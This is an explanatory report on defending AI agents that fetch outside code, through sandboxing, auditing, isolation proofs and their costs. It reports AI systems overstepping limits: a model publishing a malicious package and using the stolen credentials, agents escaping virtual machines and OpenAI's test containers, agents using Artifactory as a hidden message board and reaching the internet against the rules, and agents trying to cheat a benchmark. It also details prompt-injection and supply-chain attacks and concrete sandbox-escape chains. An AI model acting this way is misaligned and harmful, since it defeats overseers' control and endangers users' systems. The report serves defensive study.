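# Sandboxing and automated code auditing as defences for AI agents with internet access

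## Agents that fetch and run outside code, and the proposed defence

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a package installer. The user states a task, the model chooses a command, a surrounding program runs it, and the output goes back to the model as text so it can choose the next one. During ordinary work, an agent with internet access will download software written by strangers, some of it malicious, and run it, often with the user's file access and passwords.

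Sandboxing and automated code auditing are two defences against hostile code. A sandbox limits what a program can read, write, call and contact, so that a hostile program inside it can do little damage. An automated audit is an attempt to detect hostile code by examining it before anyone uses it. One proposal combines the two by having sandboxed components examine incoming code repeatedly and allowing the agent to use only what passes.

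### How outside code arrives

Incoming code is any code from outside that the agent's machine may run. The most familiar kind is the package, a bundle of reusable code that programmers download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). Anyone with a free account can publish there. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic Incident* that a Python package can run arbitrary code on installation and again on import, when another program first loads it. npm works in much the same way. Packages also pull in other packages that the user never chose. Some attackers publish packages under names that imitate well-known ones, a trick called typosquatting. Fortune (2025) reported that the spread of AI coding tools was boosting typosquatting.

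Opening a cloned repository, meaning a copy of someone else's project folder, can run code even if the user only wants to read it, because the folder can contain configuration files with commands that editors and agents run automatically. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the folder, so a command that an attacker had put in the settings ran before the question appeared. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ask first. Other tools have similar files. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a self-spreading program named Miasma planted the same malicious launcher in seven such files, across four coding tools and three package managers.

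Browsers run the scripts in web pages inside a sandbox, but web pages can also leave files on the user's computer. In October 2026 the company Forever Security described a file, found in a customer's Downloads folder, with instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to connect to an attacker's tool server and install a malicious npm package. The researchers did not know how the file had got there, but noted that a website can put one in that folder without the user clicking anything. In more than 90 percent of their attempts to reproduce the attack, Codex ran the program named in the file, according to the anoni.net community's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

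Plugins extend an editor or an agent, and skills are bundles of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Both can change after the user has accepted them. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. Tool servers, which agents usually reach through the Model Context Protocol, pose the same problem. A local server is ordinary installed software, while a remote one puts no code on the agent's machine, but its operator can change what it does at any time after approval, and its output goes straight into the text the model reads. Although model files look like pure data, some formats, such as Python's pickle, can carry commands that run when a program loads the file.

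### The Nx compromise

Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects, is installed about six million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) is the Nx team's own account of an attack on the project. The attacker exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows to steal the token that authorises publishing to npm, then used it to release malicious versions of Nx on 26 August 2025. These versions stayed available for about four hours.

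The payload, the part that does the attacker's work, was a script that npm ran automatically after installation. According to the team's advisory, listed by OSV as *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the script searched the disk for credentials and posted what it found to a new repository under the victim's GitHub account. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, lists its targets as SSH keys (which open remote logins), GitHub and npm tokens, environment variables and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also changed the victim's settings so that each new terminal would try to shut the computer down.

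The case was new because the malware used AI. It checked whether the machine had the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q, started any it found with their permission prompts switched off, and asked them in plain English to list interesting files. This worked rather badly. In the sample examined in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, about half the victims had such a tool. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and Gemini's default restriction to its working folder blocked almost a quarter of those sent to Gemini. The AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files it produced held fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets. The conventional part of the script caused most of the harm. The attack publicly leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, and in a second phase the attacker used stolen tokens to expose over 6,700 private repositories.

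Many victims did not know they had installed anything. The advisory lists AI agents among the less obvious ways a package gets onto a machine, along with editors and other packages' dependencies. One editor extension installed the newest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to install it. An AI agent asked to set up a project that evening could also have installed it without the user knowing.

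Unlike recent genuine releases, the malicious ones lacked a provenance signature, a cryptographic record of which build process produced a package. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) report in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* that the AI scanner of their company, Socket, flagged the malware. A user raised the alarm about two hours after the first release, and npm took down the main packages about two hours after that. Until then, npm kept serving them because nothing between the registry and the user's machine acted on these warning signs. The proposed defence is meant to fill that gap, but a signature check alone would not be enough. In May 2026 a worm spread to 172 packages within 48 hours, and VentureBeat reported that every malicious version carried valid provenance because the attackers had got inside the genuine build process.

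### Who attacks, and for what

Criminals account for much of this activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes TeamPCP, a financially motivated group that Google calls UNC6780 and that targets AI environments and software dependencies in particular. According to SiliconANGLE, the group has published doctored copies of tool servers and planted code in repositories that AI coding assistants clone. States are also involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon tied a North Korean group to poisoned open-source packages.

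Attackers usually want credentials, since one stolen token can give access to other systems, as the second phase at Nx showed. Others want data, such as private source code, or lasting control of the machine. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about eleven hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Arghire (2026), in *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*, reports that it surveyed the computer and then tried to open a reverse tunnel, an outgoing connection through which the attacker can get back in. The attempt failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights.

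A newer aim is to control the agent. The instruction file in the Downloads folder was meant to make Codex adopt a tool server chosen by the attacker, which would give the attacker a lasting channel into whatever Codex did next. The anoni.net community reports that the Forever researchers, using a similar file of their own, got Claude Code to redirect its traffic to their server in about half of their tests. An attacker in that position may need no technical exploit, because the agent already has legitimate access to whatever is worth stealing.

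### The defence as a pipeline

The defence has four parts: a fetcher, a sandboxed inspector, a gate, and the sandbox in which the agent runs the code that the gate admits. Companies already sell parts of it. Sharma, whose company StepSecurity is one of them, describes a service that screens new packages before developers can download them, and an analysis system that runs suspect packages in throwaway sandboxes.

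Suppose a user gives an agent a file of readings from a laboratory instrument and asks for a summary. None of the installed software can read the file's format. The agent searches PyPI and finds a small package by an unknown author, described as a reader for that format.

The fetcher downloads the package and its dependencies and stores them without running any of their code. This takes care, because some installers run a package's setup code just to find out what it depends on. The fetcher also computes a cryptographic hash of each download, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the download changes.

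The copies then go to the inspector, the sandboxed component that examines incoming code. It can apply fixed rules, such as flagging a setup script that opens a network connection. It can install and import the package and record every process, file and connection that results. It can also have a language model read the source and judge whether the code does what a package for reading instrument files should do. StepSecurity's system uses all three methods. The inspector then sends the rest of the system its verdict, which may be a single word or a page of explanation.

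The inspector also needs a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on the real PyPI during a hacking exercise. The model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access. The package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. When the scanner installed the package to inspect it, the payload ran and sent out the company's credentials, which the model used to get further into the company's infrastructure. Sharma lists precautions that would have limited the harm: running each package in a fresh sandbox with no credentials in it, monitoring everything the package does, and destroying the sandbox afterwards.

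The gate admits or blocks code according to the verdict, and the code it admits must be the same code the inspector saw. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in four major coding agents. They requested the reviewed version of a plugin by its identifier but never checked that they had received that version, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code. The gate in the example checks this by comparing the package's hash with the one the fetcher recorded. A person could do the gate's job instead, and early versions of Claude Code relied on users to approve each risky action. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of requests and paid less attention the more requests they saw.

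If the package passes the audit, it enters the agent's sandbox, which already holds the instrument file. The agent installs the package, reads the file and writes the summary. This sandbox must contain whatever the task needs, here the user's data and perhaps a network connection for delivering the result. The user's passwords and other folders can stay outside. Claude Code's sandbox, for comparison, allows writing only within the project folder and denies network access by default.

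### Three claims

The defence depends on three claims that need separate evidence. Containment means that hostile code cannot escape its sandbox. Detection means that the inspector recognises hostile code. Integrity of the verdict means that the report reaching the gate reflects an honest examination and that the examined code has not tampered with it.

Suppose the unfamiliar package does read instrument files, but also sends a copy of each one to a stranger's server. If the inspector detects the upload, the gate blocks the package. If detection fails, containment may still protect the data, provided that the agent's sandbox blocks the connection. The package might also include a comment telling the inspector's language model that the code has already passed review. This is prompt injection, text in the material an AI reads that the AI follows as if it were an instruction from its user, and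 here it aims to change the inspector's verdict. Zscaler ThreatLabz (2026) found prompt injection designed to evade AI-based scanners in Shai-Hulud, a real campaign of self-spreading malicious packages.

A sandbox rule applies to every program inside the sandbox, however innocent it looks, whereas detection always misses some hostile code. The inspector has to read hostile material and send a verdict to trusted components, so its sandbox cannot be completely closed. The claims are also not independent, because a payload that takes over the inspector may be able to write its own verdict.

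### Why tests of AI escape matter here

Some of the evidence on containment relates to a different concern, that an AI system might itself break out of its sandbox. Researchers test this by placing an agent in a sandbox and asking it to get out. Models have also escaped without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face.

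These results are relevant to hostile packages because in both cases the code starts out running inside the sandbox. An agent affects its surroundings only through the commands its tools run, and the operating system treats the resulting processes the same way whether a model or a package's author wrote the code. An attacker could therefore usually put an escape that an agent discovers into a package.

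Unlike an agent, a payload may be fixed in advance. Its author has to guess which software and network rules it will encounter, and a wrong guess may end the attack, whereas an agent can read the error message and try something else. In this respect, containing a capable agent over many attempts is a harder test of a sandbox than containing a collection of old malware. But an outside attacker can spend months preparing, rehearse on a copy of the same sandbox, and perhaps buy a zero-day, so an agent's failure within a few hours does not rule out a payload that works on the first try.

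Real attacks fall somewhere between the two. The Nx attacker released at least three different payloads in about two hours, rewriting the request to the AI tools each time. One revision described the task as penetration testing, and Wiz traced refusals by the tools to that phrase. Each payload was fixed, but it could call on a language model, which could adapt to the victim's machine. About half of the Nx victims had such an AI tool installed, and any machine that runs an agent has one by definition.

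## What isolation guarantees, and on what conditions

A sandbox's policy is the set of rules it enforces. Its trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for those rules to hold. If the trusted computing base is correct and the policy forbids an action, no program inside the sandbox can perform that action, whatever its author intended.

Isolation's guarantee applies equally to a malicious package, a legitimate package with a bug, and an agent that a web page has misled, so nobody has to judge whether the code is malicious.

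The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the trusted computing base is sound. A single flaw in it may void the guarantee, so designers try to keep it small. The second is that the policy forbids the right things, in terms that the enforcing software can check. An operating system handles files, processes and network connections, whereas the user wants a rule like "this package may read my instrument data but not pass it on". In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider observes that operating-system terms are a coarse vocabulary for stating the least access a program needs, so policies written in them often only approximate what people want.

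### One attempt to read a credentials file

Suppose the package for reading instrument files contains a payload that tries to read `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tools store the keys to a user's cloud account. To read a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the program has the right to open the file at the requested path. Without a sandbox, the package runs with the user's rights and gets the file. Sandboxes differ in which component handles this request and in how much software must work correctly to block it.

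The lightest kind of isolation adds rules to the machine's existing kernel. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls as they enter the kernel. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) explains that a seccomp filter receives only the call's number and the values in the processor's registers. The file's path is stored elsewhere in memory, so the filter cannot tell a request for a password file from a request for one of the program's own files. It could stop the payload only by forbidding the package to open any file, including the instrument data. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, adds rules about paths and can refuse access to the password file specifically.

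The tool bubblewrap starts the program with a private view of the file system. If that view omits the credentials folder, the program gets a "no such file" error when it tries to open it. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks each path in the kernel against a list of rules. With any of these filters, the trusted computing base includes the whole kernel, a very large program that the payload can still reach through every system call the filter permits.

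Kernel rules can stop forbidden actions that checks on an agent's tool calls miss. KNOX, a sandbox meant for regulators who test AI models, uses both. Its monitor compares each tool call with a plan drawn up beforehand from the user's request, while kernel rules set through seccomp and Landlock restrict what the tools do as they run. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74 percent of the forbidden actions. It stopped all the forbidden actions that the agent requested as tool calls, but only 48 percent of those that came from inside a running tool, where a malicious package's payload would act. With the kernel rules switched on, KNOX stopped every forbidden action.

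A container bundles a program with its own file system, and usually combines a private view like bubblewrap's with a seccomp filter. When the payload tries to open the credentials file, the host's kernel looks in the container's file system, where the file is absent unless someone has shared the user's home folder with the container. A container looks like a separate machine from the inside, but it uses the host's kernel, so the trusted computing base is at least as large as with the filters alone. It also includes the software that sets up the container.

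gVisor reduces the container's contact with the host's kernel. It is an ordinary program that acts as a kernel for the container, answering most system calls with its own code and making only a limited set of calls to the real kernel. The payload's request goes to gVisor, which can open only the files that the operator has made available to it. An attacker who finds a flaw in gVisor would usually still need a way past the restrictions on gVisor itself.

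A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. In the small virtual machines that Amazon's Firecracker runs, a payload's request for the user's credentials goes to this guest kernel, which searches a virtual disk that does not hold them. A payload that takes over the guest kernel controls everything in the virtual machine but still has to escape from it. Requests that cross the boundary, such as reading a disk block or sending a network packet, go to virtual devices. The operator has to trust the processor, the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) and the programs that serve the virtual devices, but not the guest kernel. Flaws in those trusted parts have allowed escapes from virtual machines.

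If the user shares a folder with the virtual machine, the operator must also trust the program outside the machine that serves the folder's files. That program must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks whether a path is permitted. Anthropic warns that if the program checks the path first, a link inside the shared folder can lead to a file outside it, such as the credentials.

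WebAssembly is an instruction format without system calls. A program in this format can only compute within its own block of memory and call functions its host provides. If none of those functions opens files outside the project folder, the payload cannot request the credentials. The operator has to trust those functions and the WebAssembly runtime, including the compiler that turns the program into machine code. Much existing software needs changes before it can run this way, and a Python package with parts written in C may not run at all.

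### Safety properties and noninterference

Most of these sandboxes monitor a program as it runs and intervene when it is about to break a rule. Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. Its decisions can depend only on the steps the program has taken so far, not on later steps or on what the program would have done in other circumstances. The analysis covers operating-system kernels, firewalls and any other mechanism that monitors a single run and halts it at a violation.

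Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that a given bad event never happens. The proof derives three conditions that any enforceable policy must meet:

- The monitor judges one run at a time. If Σ is the set of all runs a program can produce, the policy must therefore have the form "every run σ in Σ passes the test p(σ)".
- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will put it right. If a finite run fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too.
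- The monitor has to intervene at some definite point. Any run that fails the test must already fail it after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It permits everything before the first read, and after that it halts the program at the first attempt to send. Access control is also a safety property, because the bad event is a single forbidden operation. A rule that no user waits more than ten seconds qualifies too, but a rule that no user waits forever does not, because any wait might still end.

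When two monitors each enforce a safety property, running them together enforces both, so an operator can add Landlock to seccomp and a firewall to both without weakening any of them. Halting a program early never violates a safety property, though it may ruin the user's task.

The user with the instrument file wants something else, namely that strangers learn nothing about the readings. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave this kind of wish a precise form and named it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. To state this formally, let w be any sequence of commands to the system, and let p<sub>G</sub>(w) be the same sequence without the commands from group G. Write ⟦w⟧<sub>u</sub> for what user u sees after the sequence w. Group G does not interfere with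 group G′ if

⟦w⟧<sub>u</sub> = ⟦p<sub>G</sub>(w)⟧<sub>u</sub> for every sequence w and every user u in G′.

Applied to the package, the idea is that a stranger's server should receive the same traffic whatever the instrument readings are.

No single run can show whether this holds. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain in *Hyperproperties* that whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in the corresponding run without the secret commands. Suppose the package contacts its author's server three seconds after it starts, apparently to check for updates. The delay reveals nothing if it is always three seconds, but if it depends on the readings, the package is leaking them. A monitor that observes only one run can't distinguish these cases, because it records a three-second delay in both.

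Clarkson and Schneider also show that restricting a system can create a leak. Their example is a program that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A version restricted to outputting the secret bit violates that policy. A safety property, by contrast, still holds after any restriction.

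Schneider notes that a monitor can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter safety property that also rules out much else. One such property is "no sending after reading a file". It would stop the package from leaking the readings, but it would also stop the agent from sending its summary to anyone over the network.

Compilers and theorem provers are not subject to Schneider's limit, because they analyse a program's text and can check properties of all its possible runs. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's model writes each action as Scala 3 code, and the compiler checks each piece of code as a whole before any of it runs. Code can use a file or a network connection only if the surrounding program has given it a capability, a value that stands for permission to use that resource. Sensitive data sits in a container, and only functions without capabilities can process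 it, so a function that reads the data has no connection through which to send it.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system with AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt injection attacks. The attacks succeeded in 7 of 949 trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 1 of 949 with o4-mini. Some are expected to succeed because an injected instruction can still make the model misuse a capability that the task requires. The operator has to trust the compiler, the runtime and the program that hands out capabilities. A special compiler mode also has to forbid two ways around the checks, one of which is launching an external program. The system therefore offers little protection against the usual kind of incoming code, such as a Python package, because a Scala program has to launch an external program to run it.

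### What a proof of the boundary covers

Confidence in most sandboxes comes from testing and years of use. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. Its developers have also proved mathematically, with a computer checking each step, that its C code does exactly what its specification describes. For some configurations, further proofs extend this result to the machine code. Other proofs show that the specification enforces isolation, so an application cannot modify another's data without authorisation, learn its information or interfere with its access to resources.

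The record since then supports the proofs. In more than 15 years, nobody has found a functional defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. The developers have found defects in configurations without proofs, such as those for multicore processors and Intel's virtualisation extensions. Even verified configurations have had small defects in the parts that the proofs assume to be correct, including the boot code.

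seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the code that is assumed to be correct, which includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the code that manages the processor's caches. The hardware must also work as the model describes. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or work correctly, because they could overwrite the kernel. The developers regard the list as an advantage, since anyone who wants to trust the system can examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code.

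The confidentiality proof establishes a form of noninterference. This is consistent with Schneider's result because the kernel only permits or refuses operations as it runs, while the proof covers every run that its code allows. In 2013 NICTA, the Australian research centre behind the work, presented it as the first such theorem for a general-purpose kernel. The proof covered 8,830 lines of C and required that devices neither access memory directly nor deliver interrupts to applications, although the network cards and disks of an ordinary computer do both.

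The theorem does not cover timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take, for example because the two share a processor cache. The operator also has to configure the kernel correctly, since no proof helps if two supposedly isolated components are given write access to each other. An agent that needs Linux tools would normally run them in a virtual machine on top of seL4, which on Intel processors relies on unverified virtualisation support. The proofs show that a boundary can be almost free of defects, but the boundary they cover is simpler than the one around a typical agent.

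### Keeping credentials inside and connections outside apart

The strongest uses of isolation are to keep credentials outside the sandbox and to deny network access by default. A program cannot leak a key that was never in the sandbox, or send data to an outside server without a connection. Both measures let a monitor check what the program can access instead of how information flows, which a monitor cannot decide. Denying access by default also makes mistakes less dangerous. If the operator forgets to permit an address, a task fails and somebody notices. If the operator relies on a list of forbidden addresses and forgets one, the program can still reach it, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

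An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why such limits matter even for a carefully trained model. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to read the AWS credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

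The model's defences against prompt injection are designed to catch instructions that the user did not give, but here the user had entered the instructions. Auditing incoming packages would not have helped either, because there was no package to examine. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through network rules that blocked the outgoing request and file rules that kept the credentials out of reach. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, so the model could not be relied on to refuse this prompt, although repeating one prompt does not measure how often phishing succeeds in general.

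Anthropic isolates its three agent products in different ways. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the container's files last only for the session. No code runs on the user's computer. The main task is to protect Anthropic's own systems and keep customers' sessions apart.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer, in a Seatbelt sandbox on a Mac and a bubblewrap sandbox on Linux. The default policy restricts writing and network access but not reading, so a payload could read the credentials file but could not send its contents out. If the user then permits network access for some task, the payload could send them, unless the user also blocks reading the file. With the sandbox, Claude Code asks for permission 84 percent less often.

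Claude Cowork is a desktop agent for office work, and its users may not be able to judge whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that is always on, a virtual machine that uses the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows. The virtual machine can access the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the computer's password store. The virtual machine gets only a token with limited rights for one session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other credentials.

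The designs also differ in whether anything can lift the restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injection or a careless click can lead to a command running unprotected. The original version of Cowork had no such process, because the agent itself ran inside the virtual machine. Across the three products, the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have proved dependable, but a network filter that Anthropic wrote itself failed and let data out through an approved domain. Software of this kind is easy to overlook when listing the parts of the trusted computing base.

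*Airlock*, a design by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its virtual machine. The software that enforces the policy runs in a second virtual machine, and every file and network request from the agent must pass through it. Security features of the processor protect the two machines from each other and from the host's operating system, which may itself be hostile. The agent holds only fake credentials. When it makes a request to an approved address, the second machine replaces the fake credential with the real one, so the agent can use the real credential without being able to read it.

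The trusted computing base consists of the hardware, its firmware and the whole second machine, including that machine's kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of permitted online services from their guarantees, and they do not claim to close all timing channels. They also warn that an online service might repeat the real credential in its reply, exposing it to the agent. They argue from the design's structure that it is secure. Their experiments measured how well it works and how fast it runs, but did not test whether attackers could break it. No commercial processor with the necessary features was available, so they ran the speed tests on a small development board that imitated those features.

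### The costs of isolation

A stricter sandbox usually means a less useful agent. Code running in claude.ai's container cannot access files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions. Denying network access stops a payload from sending out stolen data, but also stops the agent from installing packages it needs. KNOX requires each tool call to match the plan exactly, including its parameters and its place in the sequence, so an agent that changed its approach after an unexpected result would be blocked even if the new approach was harmless. Duddu and colleagues accept this because their system is for testing models before release, where the number of blocked actions is useful information.

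LACUNA measures lost function directly. On 392 simulated customer-service tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 percent when it had to write Scala code that passed the compiler's checks, compared with 90.0 percent when it used ordinary tool calls. This gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the two results as "on par". With the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the figures were 29.1 and 33.2 percent. The gap may be partly due to models having probably seen much less Scala than Python in training. If so, it could narrow as they get better at writing Scala.

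The effect on running time is smaller, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. In Airlock's tests on 12 tasks, the average time per task rose by 7 percent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Work on the machine itself took 33 percent longer, and the connection between the two virtual machines carried 51 to 70 percent less data per second than a connection within one machine. Tasks that move large amounts of data would therefore slow down more than the average. KNOX's checks and records added less than 1 percent, not counting the overhead of running the model on protected hardware.

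A virtual machine takes longer to start than a process under an operating-system filter, and it can fail to start. When the whole Cowork agent ran inside its virtual machine, any such failure made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the program that directs the agent outside the virtual machine but kept running the agent's code inside it, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic judged the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still confines that code.

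Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the virtual machine. The servers were hard to audit inside it and tended to break when it was updated. Some also needed to reach databases on the user's computer. A hostile tool server would now start outside the sandbox, and administrators have to decide which servers to permit.

Isolation also hides activity from other defences. Many companies run security software that monitors the processes on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to such software as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not equivalent to live monitoring.

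Airlock records file activity and network connections in the second virtual machine, where the agent cannot alter the log, and sends copies to an external ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger has stored its record, which takes about a quarter of a second and lengthens the average task by a further 4 percent. An investigator can see from the log which files the agent opened and which servers it contacted, but not what the programs inside the sandbox computed.

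## Escapes through flaws in the sandbox

A flaw in a sandbox's trusted computing base can let code escape, meaning that the code gains access outside the sandbox that the policy forbids. In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from an ordinary virtual machine and from OpenAI's test environment, partly through previously unknown flaws.

### Where the flaws are

The simplest flaw is a misconfiguration, where every component works as designed but the operator has set one up wrongly, for example by sharing a folder of passwords with the sandbox. Another common mistake is to give a container access to the container engine, the program that creates containers. Code inside can then have the engine start a second container with the host's whole disk attached. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces a test of AI agents' ability to break out of containers.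 It cites surveys that list over 200 weaknesses in the software that containers depend on.

Agents often find such mistakes while doing something else. According to PentesterLab (2026), the security company ProjectDiscovery has repeatedly seen agents take unintended routes through its internal benchmarks, such as using secrets left within their reach and containers that belonged to other exercises.

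Bugs in the kernel or hypervisor that enforces a sandbox's boundary can let an agent escape. On Linux, a virtual machine usually relies on KVM, a part of the host's kernel, to run the guest's code on the real processor. It also relies on an ordinary program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, to imitate disks, network cards and other devices. A flaw in that program usually gives an attacker only the program's own rights on the host, but a flaw in KVM can give control of the whole host.

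*ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* describes a KVM flaw of this kind on Arm processors. (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue.) The flaw entered the code in April 2024, and developers fixed it in June 2026. Code inside the virtual machine could trigger it without any action on the host. The published attack ran with one kernel protection, memory address randomisation, switched off, so it may be harder on an ordinary machine. Replacing QEMU with a smaller program such as Firecracker does not remove this kind of flaw, because Firecracker also relies on KVM.

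Hardware side channels, which include the timing channels that seL4's proofs leave out, let a program infer data that it cannot read directly. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. They discard the results of wrong predictions, but traces remain in the processor's cache, and a program can sometimes work out from these traces what the discarded instructions read. Kernels contain workarounds, called mitigations, but some owners switch them off because they slow the machine down. A side channel may reveal a password, or a memory address that another attack needs, but it doesn't let code run outside the sandbox. Containers and virtual machines that share a processor are all exposed to some degree. Two cooperating programs can also use such effects to signal to each other, even in a sandbox without faults.

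Flaws can also lie in supporting services, such as network proxies and package servers. These run outside the sandbox but accept requests from it, and they often have network access or credentials that the sandbox lacks. Sandboxed code that takes over or manipulates one of these services can use that access without breaking the kernel or the hypervisor.

### The Trail of Bits test

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports a test of an ordinary virtual machine. Dinaburg works for the security company Trail of Bits and had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for security work. The agent had to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on Dinaburg's development computer and read a particular file on the host.

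The host ran Debian 12, an older release of a Linux distribution. A distribution packages software that other people develop "upstream", so upstream fixes reach users only after the distribution adopts them. Debian 12 still gets security updates but otherwise changes slowly.

Some of the conditions favoured the agent. Dinaburg started it on the host, outside the virtual machine, and gave it a remote login to the inside, because failed attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine and Dinaburg could check any finished exploit for cheating. But an agent on the host can look up which kernel and which version of QEMU it has to defeat, while a malicious package inside the machine has to work this out or guess. The host's hardware mitigations were also off, and the agent could download source code and research papers. It worked for about 12 hours with little guidance from Dinaburg, who mainly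 restarted the computer when it froze.

After about an hour the host froze for the first time. The agent had found that the kernel contained Januscape, a flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and had written its own exploit because none was public. Dinaburg counts this as the first of three escapes, although the exploit only crashed the host.

Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered. The agent turned to libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines a network connection. Debian's version had a catalogued flaw that upstream developers had already fixed. It also lacked the fix for a second bug, which had no CVE number because nobody had classed it as a security problem. The agent combined the two flaws to read and write the host's memory, and it escaped.

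For the last round, Dinaburg built QEMU and libslirp from the newest upstream source and left out every QEMU feature the machine did not need. The agent first tried to exploit a known flaw in a print server on the host, but AppArmor, a set of kernel rules that limit what each program may do, stopped it. It then noticed that the hardware mitigations were off and tried to read the host's memory through a side channel, but this was too unreliable. Next it searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries for new bugs. It eventually escaped by combining four flaws, which CyberInsider lists as one in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. Three were zero-days. Upstream developers had already fixed the fourth, one of the KVM flaws, but the fix had not reached Debian's kernel.

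The failed side-channel attack is weak evidence that such attacks are hard, because only one model tried, and only once. The missing mitigations seem to have mattered little here, since the agent failed to exploit their absence and got out through software bugs. The old distribution mattered more, as even the final escape used a flaw that a current kernel would not have had. The test does not show whether the agent could have used another zero-day instead.

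Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host again, using kernel flaws that upstream developers had already fixed, but did not escape. Dinaburg thought it might have escaped with more time, but called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target" (quoted by a reader under Bruce Schneier's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026). OpenAI has since released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

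### How a package service became the way out at OpenAI

The containers in which OpenAI tests and trains its models often have no direct internet access, but the agents in them still need to install software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agents got this software from Artifactory, a commercial JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and kept copies, so it was connected to both the internet and the containers.

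In July 2026 the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers online, and nobody had asked them to escape. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

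In May, during training, agents had discovered that they could leave files in Artifactory for other agents to read, and used it as a message board. By 26 May they had also found a way to make Artifactory contact outside addresses for them, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a zero-day to become administrators of Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Staff traced it to the test but advised that the run could continue.

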